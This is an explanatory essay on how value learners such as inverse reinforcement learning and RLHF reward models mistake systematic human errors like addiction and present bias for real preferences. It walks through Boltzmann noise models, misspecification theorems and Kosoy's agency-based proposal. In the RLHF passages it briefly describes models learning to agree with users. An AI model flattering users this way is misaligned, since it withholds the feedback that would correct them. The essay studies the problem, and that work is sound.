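# Systematic Human Errors That Value Learners Mistake for Preferences

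## How can a human mistake end up looking like a human value?

A value learner is an AI system that infers a person's preferences from their behaviour or feedback, then uses them to make recommendations, assist the person or act on their behalf. But people often do things they would rather not do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well by assuming they will smoke again tomorrow, and still fail to identify what they value.

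Two explanations fit the record of a man who smokes every day equally well. He may like cigarettes more than the health he loses by smoking, or he may prefer to be healthy but give in to the craving each day. Both explanations predict that he will smoke tomorrow, so a correct prediction doesn't help anyone choose between them. The choice matters once a system starts acting for him, because a helpful assistant would reorder his cigarettes before he runs out if the first explanation is right, but help him quit if the second is. Steinhardt and Evans point out that machine learning is good at optimising accuracy on signals we can observe, but has much less to offer for inferring the unobserved quantities in a model, such as what the smoker wants.

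### Why learn values when one could copy behaviour?

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. If coffee gets a 5 and tea gets a 3, the person prefers coffee. A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation it could face, including situations that never come up. The smoker's policy covers what he does at the kiosk, at a party and on a long flight, while his utility function describes what he wants in all of them.

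Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the main technique for inferring a utility function from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which is a utility function that scores each step, and the system searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward. By contrast, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

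AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that nobody can infer a reward function from behaviour without first assuming how preferences and behaviour relate. This assumption is called the behavioural model. The learner uses it to predict how a person with a given reward function would probably act, then gives more weight to the reward functions whose predictions fit what the person did. If the model doesn't allow for giving in to temptation, and a person smokes because they gave in, the learner can explain the smoking only through the reward function, so it treats the mistake as something the person values.

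Learning the smoker's policy directly, without inferring a utility function, would copy his mistakes along with everything else, so the copy would also buy cigarettes he wishes he didn't buy. The policy also transfers poorly to new situations. If he moves to another city, his route to the old kiosk is useless, but he still likes coffee and wants to be healthy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

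Asking people about their preferences doesn't fully get around the problem either. In slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues note that people act on preferences they cannot report in numbers, for example when driving or making detailed holiday plans. Few drivers could say how many seconds of delay they would accept for a slightly wider gap to the next car, though they make that trade-off every time they overtake.

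A more ambitious aim is to build a system that serves a person's goals better than the person does. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, calls this superimitation, in which an imitator pursues the same goals as the original agent but does so significantly better. Kosoy contrasts it with mainstream IRL, which usually aims to do equally well, or better only by being less noisy. To pursue the smoker's goals better than he does, though, a system has to know which of his actions served those goals and which were mistakes.

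Large language models have a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the developer trains the language model to score well on the reward model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists both IRL and RLHF among the methods that assume a reward or utility function models human preferences well. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), RLHF also assumes that the preferences people express reflect their intentions, although cognitive biases can make the two differ. If an annotator favours answers that confirm his existing opinion, his choices are about as misleading as the smoker's. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes how the model can then learn to agree with the user, who no longer gets the feedback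 that would have corrected him.

### Errors that cancel and errors that pile up

Some mistakes do a value learner little harm. Someone who likes coffee might sometimes hit the wrong button on a vending machine and get tea one day and soup another. These errors are random and don't consistently favour any one alternative, so after a hundred purchases coffee is plainly the favourite.

In an everyday example from the same talk slides, tonight you want to rise early, but tomorrow you want to sleep in. After a hundred such mornings, a learner has a hundred observations of you choosing bed. This is a systematic error, a departure from a person's own values that recurs in the same direction and so does not average out. More data makes things worse, because a learner that mistakes the lie-ins for free choices becomes more confident with each one that you prefer to sleep in. It ends up with a spurious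 value, a preference that a learner attributes to a person but that really results from an error. Similarly, Evans and colleagues point out that if a bias repeatedly stops someone from choosing an option they prefer, we might conclude that they don't prefer it.

Evans and colleagues tested this with a simulated diner that makes three trips through a map of restaurants. It eats at a Donut Store twice and at a Vegetarian Cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoids a Donut Store on the shortest path. A learner that makes no allowance for temptation infers that the diner prefers donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. Their learner, which does allow for temptation, assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the cafe, even though the diner had chosen donuts two times out of three. The detour is decisive because a diner who simply preferred donuts would have no reason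 to avoid them.

Fifty human judges saw the same three trips, and 54% of them said that the diner preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points either way, so the true figure could easily be half. Even so, if people inferred preferences by counting choices, nearly all of the judges would have said donuts.

### Three treatments of error

Researchers have broadly three ways of building mistakes into a value learner.

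A noise-based learner assumes that people choose better options more often and otherwise err at random. In the standard version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. This method takes little compute and works well for occasional slips, such as pressing the wrong button on a vending machine. It fails badly for a smoker who wants to quit. Random error can't plausibly explain ten years of daily smoking, so the learner infers that he prefers smoking to not smoking.

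An agency-based learner picks the simple utility function that the person's behaviour is most unusually successful at maximising. It assumes that people are competent within limits, so you can tell what they want from what they are strikingly good at getting. The function must be simple because any behaviour is perfectly successful at the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Kosoy, whose work this account follows, wants an interpretation that is "not contrived", and she offers her formal definition only tentatively. She thinks much human irrationality comes from limited computing power, limited information or random noise, and so tells us little about what people fundamentally prefer. It is far from obvious that this approach would avoid mistaking the smoker's habit for a value, since he is also rather good at getting cigarettes.

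An explicit-bias learner has a model of the person that includes named biases or beliefs, and it infers these together with the values. The learner in the restaurant test, for example, estimates how much the diner likes each restaurant, which ones the diner believes are open, and how strongly nearby pleasures pull. Later researchers have modelled other flaws. *More Than Irrational* (2025), for instance, explains irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory. For the smoker, such a learner can include the hypothesis that he values his health but is disproportionately drawn to the next cigarette. However, somebody has to choose which flaws to include. Shah and colleagues (2019) warn in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* that a particular model of human failings is a big assumption, and that performance can become arbitrarily bad if it is wrong.

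### What counts as a mistake

Separating mistakes from values requires a test, and a workable one is to count a choice as a mistake if the person would disown it when informed and after reflection. A smoker who knows the risks, has thought about them and regrets smoking is clearly making a mistake by this test. His neighbour, who smokes just as much and knows just as much but decides on reflection that the pleasure is worth it, is not, even though the two men's observed behaviour is the same.

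In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes that an AI should model people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences and about how they make decisions. He counts something as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it a bias. His examples of what the "true preferences + noise" model handles poorly include procrastination, addiction, and prejudice in people who do not want to be prejudiced. Kosoy similarly says that the interesting thing about irrational behaviour is that we recognise it as irrational, and that learning about it changes how we act. A smoker who recognised the problem long ago and still smokes is an awkward case for the second part of her claim.

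There is some evidence that people can apply such a standard to one another. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* cites as grounds for hope how often people agree about when others, or they themselves, are being irrational. In another experiment, with 120 people, Evans and colleagues showed one group a diner who set off for the Vegetarian Cafe but ended up in a Donut Store on the way, and another group a diner who took the long way round to the cafe. The first group rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation, ahead of a wish for variety or a plain preference for donuts. The second group gave its highest ratings to avoiding temptation. However, both groups had already seen the diner favour the cafe on two earlier trips, which gave them a good idea of the diner's preferences that a value learner often lacks.

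The standard for telling a mistake from a value is itself disputed. Armstrong notes that an addict may say he wants to stay addicted, but if he had never started, he might have wanted never to start. It is unclear which version of him should do the reflecting.

Six errors matter most for value learners, and each of them invites its own spurious value:

| Error | What it looks like | Spurious value it invites |
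|---|---|---|
| Present bias: extra weight on immediate outcomes, which reverses choices as the moment approaches | Plans to rise early, then sleeps in | Cares little about the future |
| Addiction | Smokes daily while wishing to quit | Wants the addiction |
| Akrasia: acting against one's own better judgement | Cleans the kitchen when the tax return is due and knows which matters more | Prefers cleaning to paying tax on time |
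| False belief | Walks to a distant shop, unaware that a nearer one is open | Likes the distant shop better |
| Loss aversion: losses weigh more than equal gains | Refuses to swap a mug for a slightly nicer one | Treasures the mug, or things as they are |
| Framing effect: the wording changes the choice and the outcomes stay the same | Accepts an operation with "90% survival" and refuses one with "10% mortality" | Wants survival in one case and something else in the other |

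The rows overlap. A man who smokes against his own better judgement, because the cigarette is here and the illness is decades away, fits the first three. False belief is different, since walking to a distant shop is sensible for someone who thinks the nearer one is closed. Learning that it is open would be enough to make them disown the trip, without any willpower or reflection, which is why the yardstick is a person who is informed as well as reflecting. Loss aversion is the least certain entry, because somebody could think the swap over carefully and decide that giving up the mug really would hurt.

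## Why does treating mistakes as random noise fail when the mistakes are systematic?

In symbols, Boltzmann rationality gives the probability that a person chooses option a as

P(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a))

where U(a) is the option's utility and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose coffee has a utility of 5 and tea has 3. If β is 1, the person is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to choose coffee as tea, so they choose coffee 88% of the time. If β is 0.5, that drops to 73%, and if β is 3, it rises to 99.8%. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they stop making mistakes. Only the gap between utilities matters, so scores of 105 and 103 predict the same behaviour as 5 and 3.

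Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace the model to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book on individual choice and to later work by Brian Ziebart and colleagues on maximum-entropy IRL. Ziebart's method assumes that a person earns as much reward as possible while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible, which gives the same formula for a single choice. Economists call the two-option version the binary logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that reward models in RLHF are usually trained with a binary logit too. So chatbot training also commonly assumes that people err at random.

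When a decision has consequences over many steps, U(a) becomes the reward from the action plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards. Under this model, the person works out all the consequences perfectly and makes mistakes only when choosing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that this doesn't capture people's limited reasoning ability.

### Ninety days out of a hundred

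Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the smoker who regrets smoking on reflection rates a day without cigarettes 1 point higher than a day with them. The true utility of smoking relative to not smoking is then −1. But he usually gives in to his craving, and he smokes on 90 days out of 100.

A learner that assumes β = 1 looks for the gap that best explains this record. The formula gives the odds of smoking as exp(gap). The observed odds are 90 to 10, or 9, so the learner infers a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of smoking, even though he prefers not to smoke.

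The estimate also appears very precise. Its standard error is 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of days and p is the share on which he smokes. For 100 days that is 1/√(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.33, which puts the right answer nearly ten standard errors away. After 10,000 days (27 years) with the same shares, the standard error is about 0.03, and the right answer is nearly a hundred standard errors away.

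Adjusting β doesn't help, because the data determine only β times the gap. Halving β doubles the inferred gap to 4.4 and doubling it halves the gap to 1.1, but the gap stays positive. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about demonstrators in general: a demonstrator who is noisier than the learner assumes appears to have a rescaled reward. But if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the learner inherits a bias that more demonstrations can't remove.

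The smoker's neighbour also wants to abstain, but he is absent-minded, and on 30% of days he does the opposite of whatever he intended. This error affects both options equally. He smokes on about 30 days out of 100, so the learner infers a gap of ln(30/70), or about −0.85. The size of the gap depends on how often he slips, but its sign is right at any slip rate below half. Craving, unlike absent-mindedness, turns intended abstinence into smoking but never the reverse.

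### Good predictions from a wrong model

Choosing the system that predicts best can fail to expose a mistake like the one about the smoker, and can even favour it. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that infers the goal could get all 100 days right, but even small errors in its model of the plan may make its predictions worse than those of the system that has the person's values wrong.

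Incomplete data can make this worse. Steinhardt and Evans note that internet companies have long records of individual users, but only of what they do online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every evening but omit the exam and internship that were the reason for the reading.

They also show how a learner that allows for noise misreads a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to write a paper, which takes 1 unit of effort, and she waits until the last day. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or never. After she has waited six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the learner infers that her choices are extremely noisy and returns to roughly its original belief about how much she cares. A second learner, which allows for the possibility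 that she gives extra weight to the present, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

A learner can be wrong about more than the noise in a person's choices. If it thinks someone could have done something when they couldn't, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid doing it. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when attacked. Whether the blow is evidence about his values depends on what happened in his head beforehand, which the learner never observes.

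### How wrong can the model be?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed unlimited data and asked when the learner still infers a usable reward function. Their weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

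A Boltzmann learner meets the weaker standard, finding the right best policies, if and only if the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best action most often. The person doesn't otherwise have to follow the Boltzmann formula, so the learner can still succeed with the absent-minded neighbour. It fails with the smoker, because his most frequent action is the one he regrets. The stronger standard is much harder to meet, because the learner can be wrong about β but about nothing else. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can't meet even the weaker standard if its model has any error.

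Skalse and Abate also found that the learner needs the right discount rate, which sets how much less a reward is worth for each step it lies in the future. They guessed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward, but in a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for the exact opposite ranking. However small the error in the discount rate, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one. Most pairs of reward functions are about that far apart, so in the worst case the learner does no better than if it had picked one at random.

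Suppose a reward function gives you 950 points for entering a café and takes away 1,000 points one step later, when you leave. If you discount by a factor of 0.95 per step, the later loss counts as 950 points now, so the two cancel and the café has no effect on your behaviour. A learner watching you therefore can't rule out that this is your reward function. But if it then plans for you with a factor of 0.94, the loss counts as only 940 points now, and every visit appears to gain you 10. If the original rewards had been a thousand times bigger, every visit would appear to gain you 10,000, and the learner would put visits to a café you don't care about ahead of everything else.

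Perhaps nobody has a reward function like that. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single counterexample is enough to fail their worst-case test, and that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem. But it's hard to be sure that the true one isn't ruled out too. They also note that researchers' estimates of how people discount the future vary a lot, so a learner is unlikely to have exactly the right discount rate. Their proof covers models with a constant discount rate per step, and they leave open whether it extends to hyperbolic discounting, the standard model of present bias.

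Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had earlier reached a more hopeful conclusion, despite a worst-case result of their own. For any set of observed actions in a task with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. They do this by changing the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that appear in the data, which they consider too contrived to worry about much.

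Their average-case result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it: if you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, better chocolate won't make you switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D measures how far the model's predicted choices are from the person's actual choices, and c is larger when choices respond more sharply to the reward. A better model of people therefore lowers the ceiling on the error.

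The smoker's D is not small. Someone who preferred abstaining by 1 point and erred only at random would smoke on about 27 days out of 100, but he smokes on 90. This gives a D of about 0.89, which is enough for the learner to get his preference backwards. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D for people who undervalue the future. With four possible actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.95 and a true one of 0.90, their formula gives a limit of 80, which is far too loose to guarantee a small D.

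Their experiments are more encouraging. They had 10 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then tested learners whose model of the human was a mixture of this program and a near-optimal player. The closer the mixture was to the imitation program, the better the learner inferred where the pad was. But this improvement was to be expected, because the learner only had to infer one number and the researchers also used the imitation program as the true human, so the learner's model was exactly right at that end of the mixture.

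Skalse and Abate object that, by Hong and colleagues' measure of error, a very weak preference for tea is almost the same as a very weak preference for coffee, even though the two lead to opposite choices. They also say that Hong and colleagues never establish whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues give an example where it fails, and warn that anyone relying on their guarantee in such a case could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it.

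### What it costs to assume noise

Neither set of theorems shows how inaccurate the inferred preferences become with ordinary human biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with simulated people, partly because nobody can check an inferred preference against a real person's true one. They produced different biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. This equation defines the value of a situation as the reward of the best available action plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to.

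| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Soften it, so that worse actions sometimes win | Random slips |
| Chances of each outcome | Tilt them towards good outcomes, or make the likely ones more certain | Optimism, illusion of control |
| Size of the reward | Make losses count for more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards over time | Count the peak instead of the total | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
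| Discounting | Shrink future rewards faster, or ignore everything after a few steps | Short-sightedness |

One study simulated systematic biases in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and measured how much probability the learner gave to the true one. A learner that knew the person's bias did far better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, which treats mistakes as random noise. Assuming Boltzmann rationality could even be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

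In one example, a small grid has a reward at the top and another at the bottom. A short-sighted person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and walks to it. Under the Boltzmann model, a person would do this only if the bottom reward were worth nearly as much as the top one. The learner therefore infers that the person values the two about equally, even if they would much prefer the top one and just didn't look far enough to find it.

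Chan and colleagues also found that a learner that got the type of bias right but its strength wrong often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that assumed steep discounting also did better than the Boltzmann learner when the person actually ignored everything beyond a few steps. These findings are compatible with Skalse and Abate's result about discount rates. Chan and colleagues' learner had only 64 possible reward functions to consider, which left little room for rewards like those of the café that pays you to enter and charges you to leave.

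A correctly modelled bias can reveal more about someone's preferences than perfect rationality would. If someone prefers coffee to tea and never makes mistakes, they always pick coffee, whether they like it slightly more or vastly more. Someone who makes random mistakes picks tea more often when the difference is small, so how often they pick it shows how strong their preference is.

The same thing happened in a simulated driving task, where a car had to merge into traffic and the learner had to infer which of four reward settings the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the learner did barely better than guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot. Because their behavior depended on their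 preferences, as the diner's detour around the donut shop did, watching them roughly halved the number of possible reward settings.

All of this depends on the learner having the right model, and Chan and colleagues say that a learner needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it. In their experiments, which used only simulated people, every type of bias except loss aversion improved inference at some strength, but many settings made it worse, especially the extreme ones. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) follows up on the general idea by trying to estimate people's biases from their behaviour instead of treating them as decision noise.

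### Allowing for habits

Another option is to keep the Boltzmann formula but change what it applies to. In an example from Laidlaw and Dragan, a person can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A human observer would predict route A on the fifth day. A standard Boltzmann model still predicts route B, because it takes the person's goal of getting to work as given and treats each day's choice as independent.

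Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy, with probability proportional to exp(β × the policy's expected total reward). They call this the Boltzmann policy distribution. "Always take route A" is only slightly worse than "always take route B", so it starts out fairly likely, and after four days it is the best guess. The model therefore allows for a person who makes the same mistake every time.

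They tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players make soup together. The standard Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than chance in all three kitchens tested. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on large amounts of data from other players, even though it had less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person. Simulated robot partners built on the new model also cooperated better than those built on the standard model, though giving them a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference.

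But Laidlaw and Dragan assumed that the reward was known, which is reasonable for a game about making soup but not when the goal is to learn a person's values. They expect their model to improve reward inference too, but leave testing this to future work. They also assume that people are close to optimal, and the smoker may not be.

A rough calculation suggests that the approach would make the learner less overconfident about the smoker without correcting its conclusion. The calculation compares the hypothesis that he prefers smoking by 2.2 points with the hypothesis that he prefers abstaining by 1 point. If his 100 days are separate choices, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by more than 10³⁸ to 1. If he made a single choice between a habit of smoking and a habit of abstaining, with the same utility gaps, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. Much less extra evidence, such as the smoker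 saying that he wants to quit, could then change the learner's conclusion, but without it the learner would still infer that he prefers smoking.

### The same assumption in chatbot training

RLHF developers fit reward models much as the learner fitted the smoker's preferences. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, they look for the rewards that make people's recorded comparisons most probable, and the comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. A bias that most raters share therefore passes into the reward model.

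A reward model can get the direction of a preference wrong even when the raters' average choice gets it right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers, a, b, c and d. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the reward model has to compromise. On average, raters favour a and b as a group over c and d, but the best-fitting scores put a and b lower. The numbers are invented, so the example shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens with real raters.

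*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes varying β between comparisons so that choices probably distorted by a bias count for less. This could work if some of the feedback is free of the bias and the system can tell which. For the smoker, it would mean giving little weight to the cigarettes he lights during a craving and more to what he does when he is calm, such as booking an appointment at a quit-smoking clinic. If the learner only has the 100 days of smoking and not smoking, there are no calm choices to favour, and lowering β for all of them would only make his supposed love of cigarettes look stronger.

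## Does asking which goal a person pursues most capably avoid the mistake?

Someone crosses an unfamiliar city on three buses and reaches a bakery two minutes before it closes. Few random sequences of buses would have taken them there, so they probably meant to get to the bakery. An agency-based learner relies on this kind of inference.

Kosoy used this idea in PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a plan for an AI that would identify the person who built it, infer their utility function and act on it. She has since renamed the plan twice, and its current name is Computational Superimitation. In PreDCA, the probability that a person has the utility function U is

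P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by U as the person does)

The probability in the denominator measures competence. If only one in 1,024 random policies would achieve U as well as the person does, dividing by 1/1,024 makes U 1,024 times as likely. K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates it. Each extra bit makes U half as likely. This penalty is meant to rule out the goal of acting exactly as this person acts.

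Taking logarithms puts competence and length on the same scale:

score(U) = log₂(1/Pr) − K(U)

If a person pursues a goal better than all but one in 1,024 random policies, that adds 10 bits to the goal's score. The goal therefore outscores one that every policy achieves, as long as its description is less than 10 bits longer.

### Scoring the smoker

In another example with made-up numbers, the smoker who wants to quit is tempted 10 times and smokes 7 of those times. A random policy flips a fair coin each time. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of 10 flips, 176 lead to 7 or more cigarettes, so a random policy does at least as well as he does at the goal "wants smoking" about 17% of the time. That probability corresponds to log₂(1,024/176), or about 2.5 bits.

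He succeeds only 3 times if his goal is "wants health". Of the 1,024 sequences, 968 have at least 3 successes, so this goal scores 0.1 bits. If the two goals take equally long to describe, "wants smoking" is 5.5 times as likely as "wants health". With only this record, an agency-based learner makes the same mistake as the Boltzmann learner.

Now add 10 choices that he makes when he isn't tempted, such as whether to book an appointment at the quit-smoking clinic or stock up on cigarettes at the supermarket. In 9 of them he does what is best for his health. These are the scores for all 20 choices, before the penalty for length:

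| Goal | Choices that serve it | Random policies that do as well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants smoking | 8 of 20 | 87% | 0.2 |
| Wants health | 12 of 20 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Smoke when tempted, plan for health otherwise | 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 7.4 |

"Wants health" now ranks above "wants smoking", which is correct. But the mixed goal in the last row, a spurious value, ranks above both. An assistant that adopted it would give him a cigarette whenever he had a craving and book his clinic appointments in between.

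The mixed goal leads "wants health" by 5.4 bits, so it wins unless its description is more than 5.4 bits longer. This lead is smaller than the 8 bits a text file typically uses to store one letter. The description has to define a tempting moment and reverse the scoring there, which would probably take more than 5.4 bits in an ordinary programming language. It might take less in a language that already had a short word for temptation.

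Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can easily exceed 5.4 bits. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks whether the inferred utility function would stay roughly the same after such a switch. She thinks this is unlikely for an arbitrary policy, because there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock, but she expects it for strongly agentic policies. The smoker's policy falls somewhere between an arbitrary policy and a strongly agentic one.

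A longer record doesn't help. With 100 tempting moments and 100 planning choices in the same proportions, "wants health" scores 8.5 bits and the mixed goal scores 59. The mixed goal's lead grows from about 5 bits to about 50, while the penalty for a goal's length stays the same.

The result also depends on which choices are recorded. People have cravings far more often than they book clinic appointments. With 100 tempting moments and 10 planning choices, again in the same proportions, "wants smoking" scores 9.4 bits and "wants health" scores almost nothing. The same man with the same habits can appear to want health in one record and cigarettes in another.

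So far every choice has counted equally, so skipping one cigarette matters as much as booking an appointment. If each planning choice counts as much as three cigarette choices, "wants health" scores 5.2 bits on the original 20 choices instead of 2.0, and the mixed goal's lead shrinks from 5.4 bits to about 3.5. Weighting the choices seems to describe what he cares about more sensibly, but the learner would also have to infer the weights, and they make the function longer.

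### From random policies to short programs

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the version of Kosoy's definition that uses random policies draws them from a prior that favours simplicity, rather than by coin flips. Roughly, a policy is a computer program, and a program k bits long has a probability of about 2^(−k) of being drawn. Always smoking is a very short program, so it is drawn often, however many days the record covers.

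The simplicity prior solves one problem with the coin flips. Under coin flips, the mixed goal's score gains bits with every further choice, so it eventually exceeds any fixed penalty. Under the simplicity prior, "smoke when tempted, otherwise plan for health" is itself a short program. Many random policies therefore do at least as well by the mixed goal as the smoker does, and the goal's score stops growing.

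But "wants smoking" and "wants health" now score very low too. A policy that fulfils either goal perfectly is about as short as the goal itself, so the competence term roughly cancels with the penalty. A goal scores well only if achieving it is hard, meaning that no short program would do as well. Choosing whether to have a cigarette is easy, but a smoker may also be good at harder things, such as finding an open tobacconist at midnight in a foreign town or a clinic with evening appointments that fit around his shifts. This learner would need to know much more about his life than how often he smokes, and it isn't obvious that he would be better at quitting than at getting cigarettes.

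Kosoy's preferred measure is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM, which drops the probability altogether:

ADAM(π) = highest value, over all U and M, of [K(π′) − K(U, M)]

Here π is the person's policy, U is the goal, and M is their starting beliefs about the world. π′ is the shortest policy that, judged by those beliefs, would achieve U at least as well as π does. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of the goal and beliefs together. Suppose the shortest policy that would serve a woman's goals as well as her own is 1,000 bits long, and her goals and beliefs take 300 bits to describe. This interpretation of her behaviour then scores 1,000 − 300 = 700.

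Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. A policy can't score much more than its own length, because its own program does exactly as well as the policy. The score is infinite for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, because no computer program can match it.

ADAM is closely related to the probability version. If the shortest policy that does as well as the person is k bits long, a random program does as well with probability at least about 2^(−k), so the competence term in the probability version is at most about k. Kosoy doesn't know whether the two versions always agree up to a constant. She slightly prefers ADAM because she knows that some policies have a score about equal to the length of their whole description, and she can't show this for the probability version.

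Because ADAM fits beliefs along with goals, it can also explain a mistake as the result of a false belief. If a man walks to a distant shop, the best interpretation may be that he thinks the nearer one is closed. ADAM has no similar way to represent a craving, which is neither a belief nor a goal he endorses. To infer a utility function U, Kosoy starts with a simpler version that takes the person's beliefs as known and searches only for a U with the highest or nearly highest score.

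### How far along is the proposal?

Nobody can calculate ADAM exactly for a real person, because it relies on the lengths of shortest programs, which no algorithm can compute in general. Kosoy notes in the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that measuring a policy's performance is also uncomputable, because it involves the simplicity prior.

One commenter argued that some very capable policies would get low scores. A short program can search through an enormous number of plans and choose the best one according to U. It would take impractically long to run, but its description is barely longer than that of U. Since it does as well as nearly any policy, the first term in ADAM is never much bigger than K(U), and the score stays small. By the same reasoning, a human would presumably get a low score too, since a big enough search would achieve their goals at least as well as they do.

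Kosoy agreed that this was an important point and said it was why she expected this form of ADAM to be only a "toy model". A more realistic version would also count the computing time a program needs, so an extremely slow search would no longer be an easy way to match a person. That would probably help with real people, who are good at getting things done quickly with limited brainpower.

Another open question is whether even a perfect agent's behaviour is enough to identify its goals. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, then around any history they are the same apart from a change of scale. When a commenter asked about small changes far from the optimal policy, she called the conjecture as stated "obviously false". A copy of the original utility function that is set to zero after some action the agent never takes would lead to exactly the same behaviour,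 so you can't tell from that behaviour which function the agent has. For example, if someone never sets foot in casinos, you can't tell from what they do how they would value an evening in one.

Kosoy has suggested ways to repair the conjecture and says other versions might be true. A commenter offered another pair of utility functions that share a best policy, which is to take the same action every time. That policy is too simple to have an infinite score, so the example doesn't meet the condition Kosoy had in mind. The commenter suspected that the problem would remain with a complex enough policy, but found it hard to construct an example.

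Kosoy's later work includes papers on online learning and on regret bounds, which limit how much worse a learner does than the best available strategy. Results like these could help show that an AI learns well, but they are about learning in general, and a person's mistakes raise the further question of which goal the AI should learn. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the agenda still has more open problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them.

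Even if ADAM succeeds, Kosoy sees a further obstacle to pursuing someone's goals better than they do. Presumably a learner can infer a utility function almost perfectly only when the score goes to infinity, but then the person is already acting optimally and needs no help. When the score is finite, errors in the inferred function might cancel any gains from pursuing it more effectively.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to get around this by giving the AI an advantage that the person lacks, preferably faster computing hardware. If a person does nearly as well as possible with the brain they have, their behaviour could still reveal their goals, and an AI with more computing power could pursue those goals more effectively. This would work for someone who chose a poor pension because comparing 40 of them would take all weekend. It would work much less well for the smoker, because more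 thinking power wouldn't necessarily remove his cravings.

### Do mistakes come from limited resources?

Kosoy explains human irrationality in reply to the objection that people have no utility function. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* names two sources of human error besides a shortage of computing power or information, as in the pension example.

One is mistakes that become negligible in the long run, which she calls error terms that vanish in the relevant asymptotic regime. For example, a new commuter may take the wrong bus a few times, but after five years those trips hardly affect the average journey. The other is random noise, or another effect outside the person's cognitive algorithm, such as a slip of the hand.

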